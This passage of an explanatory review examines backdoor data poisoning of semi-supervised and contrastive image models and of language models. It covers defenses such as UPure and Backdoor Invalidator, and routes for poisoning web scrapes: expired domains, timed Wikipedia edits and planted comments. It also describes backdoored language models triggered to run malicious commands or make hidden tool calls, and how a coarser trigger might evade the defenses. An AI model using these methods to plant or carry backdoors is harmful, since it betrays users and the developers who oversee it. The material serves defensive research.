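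More data may not be the full explanation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, yet the backdoor survived. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the attack on FixMatch still succeeded 95.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 after fine-pruning, which includes a fine-tuning step. If plain fine-tuning nearly removes the backdoor, pruning some neurons first should not help it survive. This suggests that details such as the learning rate differed between the two defenses and may matter as much as the data.

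Wang and colleagues' comparison of existing defenses also has problems. Their SVHN results for the grid trigger are identical to the original results, so they cannot help settle the disagreement. Their STL-10 figures for each of the four existing defenses are the same for two different triggers, which is probably a mistake. The CIFAR-10 figures have neither problem. Fine-tuning can apparently remove this backdoor under some conditions, but none of the three studies establishes which conditions, and a defender with only 100 labels should not count on it.

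### UPure: adding noise to fine detail

Only two research groups appear to have built defenses against this attack. Lee and colleagues developed UPure, short for "unlabeled data purification", which alters every unlabeled image before training. The defender therefore does not need to find the poisoned images or have any extra clean data.

UPure uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from coarse to fine. It adds random noise to the finest patterns and converts the result back into an image:

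$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{T}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{T}(x) + m \odot \eta\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where

- $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ the altered one;
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the transform and $\mathcal{T}^{-1}$ its inverse;
- $m$ equals 1 in a 16-by-16 block of the highest frequencies and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry;
- $\eta$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

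This targets the grid because its bright lines are one pixel wide and one pixel apart, which is the finest repeating pattern a digital image can hold. The shape of a horse or ship, by contrast, depends mostly on coarser patterns.

The attack's success rate fell below 2% in 17 of the 18 combinations, and to zero in ten of them. The exception was ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10, where the rate was still 29.6%. Lee and colleagues suspect that ReMixMatch's rescaling of its predictions interferes with the defense. ReMixMatch also lost the most clean accuracy, which fell from 90.9% to 81.7% on STL-10 and from 72.6% to 61.8% on CIFAR-100. FixMatch lost only 1.8 points on CIFAR-10.

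In Lee and colleagues' own results, plain fine-tuning did better than UPure for ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10. It reduced the attack's success rate to 1.8% and gave higher clean accuracy. UPure's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the conditions fine-tuning needs to work, which are uncertain.

The trigger can also lower accuracy when the attack's success rate is zero. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a UDA model trained with UPure classified 93.6% of clean images correctly but only 77.5% of triggered ones, although the trigger no longer sent images to the target class.

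Lee and colleagues support UPure with a calculation of how likely the trigger is to fail. If each of $K$ high-frequency components changes with probability $q$, and the trigger fails once at least $\beta$ of them have changed, then

$$p_{\text{fail}} \ge \sum_{L=\beta}^{K} \binom{K}{L}\, q^{L}(1-q)^{K-L}.$$

The formula does not account for how much each component changes. Continuous random noise changes practically every component it touches, so $q$ is 1 and the formula predicts that the trigger will certainly fail, however faint the noise is. Experiments are needed to test whether faint noise really disables the trigger.

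Lee and colleagues report an image fidelity of 45.4 decibels, which means the noise typically changes a pixel by about 1.4 brightness steps out of 255, compared with 30 for the bright pixels of the trigger. Noise this weak would not hide the grid. The experiments are good evidence that UPure works against this trigger, but the theory may not explain why.

### Backdoor Invalidator: blurring, exclusion and mixing

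Wang and colleagues combined three methods in a defense called Backdoor Invalidator and published a journal version of the work in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2026. The defense first blurs all the training images, labeled and unlabeled, to weaken fine patterns such as the grid.

In the first stage of training, the model also learns which classes an unlabeled image does not belong to. The program marks class $j$ as excluded with probability $\sigma_t\,(1 - g_j(x))$, where $g_j(x)$ is the model's probability for class $j$ and $\sigma_t$ is the share of images whose lightly and strongly augmented copies get the same prediction. For example, if $\sigma_t$ is 0.9 and the model gives an image a probability of 0.97 for "horse" and 0.01 for "ship", the program marks "not a ship" 89% of the time and "not a horse" less than 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue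 that a model can easily link a trigger to one class but has more trouble using it to rule out all the others.

Under the assumptions of their own theorem, learning from excluded classes eventually leads to the same best classifier as learning from ordinary pseudo-labels, which complicates this argument. If those assumptions hold, the protection probably comes from slowing how fast the model learns the trigger while it picks up real features, rather than from making the trigger useless as a clue. That would fit the design, whose second stage brings back ordinary pseudo-labels and blends the unlabeled images with clean labeled ones.

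For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the three methods together cut the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 2.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.4%. Blurring alone cut the success rate to 8.9%, and learning from excluded classes alone cut it to 1.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 86.4%. Combining the methods therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a slightly higher success rate than learning from excluded classes alone. On CIFAR-100, the combination still lowered clean accuracy from 71.1% to 65.4%.

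Lee and colleagues found blurring far more harmful. It reduced FixMatch's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.8% to 64.8%. They blurred only the unlabeled images, so their model had to learn from sharp and blurred images at once, whereas Wang and colleagues blurred the labeled images too. The blur strength may also have differed.

Backdoor Invalidator's main weakness is that it needs many labels. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, it reached a clean accuracy of only 78.1%, compared with the 88.6% that Sohn and colleagues reported for undefended FixMatch with the same number. It therefore reduces accuracy most when labels are scarce, which is when semi-supervised learning is most useful. It also weakened under heavier poisoning of CIFAR-100. At a poisoning rate of 1%, where there are as many poisoned samples as samples in the entire target class, the attack succeeded 21.3% of the time.

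### Attackers who adapt the trigger

Both groups' defenses also worked in tests against other existing triggers, including a less visible one that hides its pattern in the image's frequencies. Neither group tested an attacker who knows the defense and redesigns the trigger to evade it. This is a serious gap, because both defenses rely at least partly on the trigger being a fine pattern, and the attacker chooses the spacing of the grid lines.

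A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Blurring with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation $\gamma$ pixels reduces the contrast of regular stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels to a fraction

$$e^{-2\pi^2\gamma^2/p^2}$$

of its original value. With $\gamma = 1$, the setting that Wang and colleagues used, stripes that repeat every two pixels keep about 1% of their contrast. Stripes that repeat every four pixels keep 29%, and every eight pixels 73%. UPure has a similar limit, since it adds noise only to the finest patterns, and Lee and colleagues note that disturbing the coarse ones would remove the content that the model needs to learn.

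A coarser grid might be a worse trigger in other ways, such as by making the poisoned images harder to recognize. Backdoor Invalidator would also still have its other two methods, while UPure has only the noise and whatever augmentation the algorithm applies.

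## What the result means for training on scraped data

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that real applications of semi-supervised learning cannot rely on unlabeled data that nobody has inspected. They want developers to inspect or pre-process this data, design algorithms that withstand poisoning, or do both. A filter could look for patterns that fit their three lessons or for unusual frequencies in the image. They left that work to others, who have since produced UPure and Backdoor Invalidator.

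Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr are mainly concerned with data "scraped off the Internet", but in their experiments the poisoned images were already in the training set, which never held more than about 100,000 images. Whether their advice applies to a real scrape depends on whether an attacker can get images into it, how many images the attack needs at that scale, and whether the victim's training method is vulnerable to it.

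### Getting poisoned data into a scrape

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can exploit the delay. When a website's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put different pictures at the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different data.

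At 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset priced. The table shows the minimum share of images that $1,000 would buy control of in six datasets, and the approximate number of images.

| Dataset | Images listed | Share for $1,000 | Images controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 |
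| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |

Only the two small face datasets reach the 0.2% share that Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned, but an attacker could still poison hundreds of thousands of images in the web-scale datasets.

To find out whether people still download these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests without serving any pictures. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of a real attack in two of the datasets and found none.

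This route suits the attack on semi-supervised learning well because the attack works without false labels, so the buyer does not need to control the captions. The buyer can upload any photograph of a horse with the trigger on it, ideally at an address whose caption already mentions a horse.

Carlini and colleagues' other method, frontrunning, targets datasets built from periodic copies of a website. Volunteers usually revert vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but the official process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, leaving moderators too little time to revert the change. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter the copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that limits on editing and bans on abusive addresses would keep a real attacker well below that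 figure.

Comment sections offer a wider route for text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random crawled page would end up in a language model's training data:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The rate of successful poisoning depends on the share of pages with comments, the share of planted comments that survive text extraction, and the share of those that pass the language and quality filters. At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

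Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia contributes to a typical training set. But this is an upper limit that assumes an attacker comments on every suitable page in the crawl. The planted text averaged under 40 words, so the share of poisoned words would be much lower. They also simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, where protections against bots might have blocked some. They examined online advertisements too, but these failed as a route because the ads' text does not appear in the scraped pages.

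In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and other co-authors examined poisoning in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. They argued that earlier attacks assumed control of implausibly many devices, and concluded that real systems are highly robust even with simple, lightweight defenses. The semi-supervised study limits what the attacker knows but assumes the attacker can supply 0.2% of the data. By the standard of the 2021 paper, it would also need to show that someone could supply that share of a real scrape.

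### Whether the share or the number matters

One person could collect the 100 poisoned images for CIFAR-10 by hand, but the same 0.2% of a scrape of 100 million images is 200,000. The experiments do not show whether an attacker would need 100 images or 200,000 at that scale. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the poisoning rate only within datasets of fixed size, so the share and the number of poisoned images always changed together.

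The number of images an attacker must poison in a larger dataset probably depends on how long the victim trains. On CIFAR-10, FixMatch trained on each poisoned image about 1,800 times. If the victim ran the same number of steps on 100 million images, the model would train on each image only about once, so the attacker would again need to poison about 0.2% of the data for the model to encounter poisoned images as many times in total. If the victim trained for longer as the dataset grew, a fixed number of poisoned images would keep more of its effect.

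Language model developers usually do train for longer when they have more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

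The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller dataset). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors, and the team did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

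Later work supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters for backdoors, but not that there is a universal threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a model issue hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000 examples.

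*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for an attack that made a model mention Catholicism more often. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 among 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered. This is probably because the behavior did not depend on a trigger, so clean examples directly contradicted the poisoned ones. In an attack that uses a trigger, the clean examples don't contain it and so teach the model little about what it means.

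Clean data can even help the attacker. In one test in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all "7". The trained model then classified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. It rose because the digits 0 to 4 themselves no longer predicted the label "7", while the patch still did.

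The clean-label attack on semi-supervised learning would probably not benefit in the same way. Unpoisoned images of horses also get the label "horse", so the model can learn to predict the label from features other than the trigger. This is one reason not to assume that a near-constant number would hold for image classifiers.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a harder behavior, in which a computer-operating model runs a malicious command when it encounters a trigger, even after extensive clean training. They planted ordinary-looking documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as fact. With 0.1% of the original training text poisoned and a rare string of characters as the trigger, their largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of prompts. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents,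 or 0.0005% of the text, this fell to 1.4%.

That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, for a much weaker result. But the documents were shorter, so the total amount of planted text was similar, at about 500,000 tokens compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' study. The difference therefore probably comes from the harder behavior and the later clean training.

The number of poisoned documents also matters less if the attacker only wants to damage a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a language model performs worse on clean text as the poisoned share grows. An attacker with a few hundred documents can thus hope to plant a simple backdoor without visible loss of quality.

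### Where the training targets come from

These language-model results do not confirm the mechanism that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, which depends on correct pseudo-labels. A language model learns to predict the next token in the scraped text, so the attacker can write both the trigger and the response that should follow, and the attack does not depend on the model's guesses. In this respect, scraped text is more exposed than unlabeled images, because its author has the same control as a dirty-label attacker.

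Language models then go through further training, and the evidence is mixed on how much poison survives it. Graf and colleagues planted claims that favored one company over its competitor. In their largest model, the poison increased the preference for that company by 19.0 percentage points after the first stage of training, but by only 2.6 points after fine-tuning on clean conversations. Larger models lost a larger share of the effect.

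Hu and colleagues found instead that larger models were more vulnerable. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, their smallest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts, and their largest did so on 92.7%. The two studies' results may differ because clean conversations can correct a general preference but rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the model's response to it.

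Self-supervised image models are a closer comparison, since they too learn from unlabeled pictures. The most relevant type is contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent two distorted copies of each image similarly. Many versions also train it to represent different images differently. If a trigger survives in both copies, the model can easily use it to match them. The model can then represent poisoned images similarly even though it never assigns them a class.

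Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, used this effect against models that sort unlabeled images into groups. They poisoned a small fraction of the images, and the trained models then put images with the trigger in the wrong groups while still sorting clean ones reasonably well. The attack was stronger on some datasets than on others. The backdoor therefore doesn't need pseudo-labels from a classifier, but the trigger must still survive augmentation, as in semi-supervised learning.

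Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2026, assume an attacker very similar to the one in the semi-supervised study, who publishes triggered images of the target class for others to scrape. The defense looks for poisoned images during training. It measures how crowded the area around each image's representation $x_i$ is by

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{d_k(x_i)},$$

where $d_k(x_i)$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbor. Poisoned images tend to crowd together because they share the trigger. Some clean images do too, so the program compares the most crowded ones with ten known clean images per class and keeps as suspects those that are far from every class. It then trains the model to spread the suspects apart and continues on the remaining data.

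Zhu and colleagues report that their approach makes the attack much less successful with little loss of accuracy. It is one way to follow the recommendation to design more robust algorithms. It might also suit semi-supervised learning, where the trainer already has a few labeled images per class, but they tested it only on contrastive learning.

Developers still train large systems on pseudo-labels, notably for speech recognition. OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3 (2023) on about 4 million hours of audio that an earlier version had transcribed. Nvidia trained an English model in its Parakeet series (2025) on about 110,000 hours of machine-transcribed speech and 10,000 hours transcribed by people.

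Such systems depend on a model's guesses about data nobody has inspected. But an existing model makes the transcripts before training starts, so learning the trigger during training could not gradually change them in the attacker's favor, as it may change the labels in FixMatch. The output is also a sentence instead of one of ten classes, so the attack on image classifiers does not transfer directly.

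### What data collectors can check

Carlini and colleagues recommend that publishers attach a cryptographic hash to each image, a short code that changes if the file changes in any way. Users can then reject altered files. Six of the datasets adopted the idea, but the check can also reject images that were harmlessly resized or re-encoded. Of the 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a user who enforced the check would lose the other 1.8 million.

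Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning, but a poisoned picture that was already online when the publisher made the list would pass the check. Wikipedia could counter frontrunning by holding each copy for a day before release and applying corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators revert 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

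Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Hu and colleagues also favor trusted sources, because a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. Testing a suspicious batch separately may also miss a backdoor. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a language model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone showed no sign of the backdoor, but when they added 100,000 clean examples, it responded to the trigger 72% of the time.

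Official guidance largely agrees with this advice. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes cleaning the training data and using more robust training methods among its countermeasures to poisoning, the same two that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, which covers split-view poisoning and frontrunning. The agencies ask organizations to use reliable sources, keep records of where data came from, and verify the data with hashes and digital signatures.

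Both documents are voluntary. The checks in the joint guidance are most useful when a dataset has an identifiable publisher and a trusted original. A genuine photograph with a faint grid on it, collected in an open scrape, may have neither, and the collector would still need to examine or alter the image.
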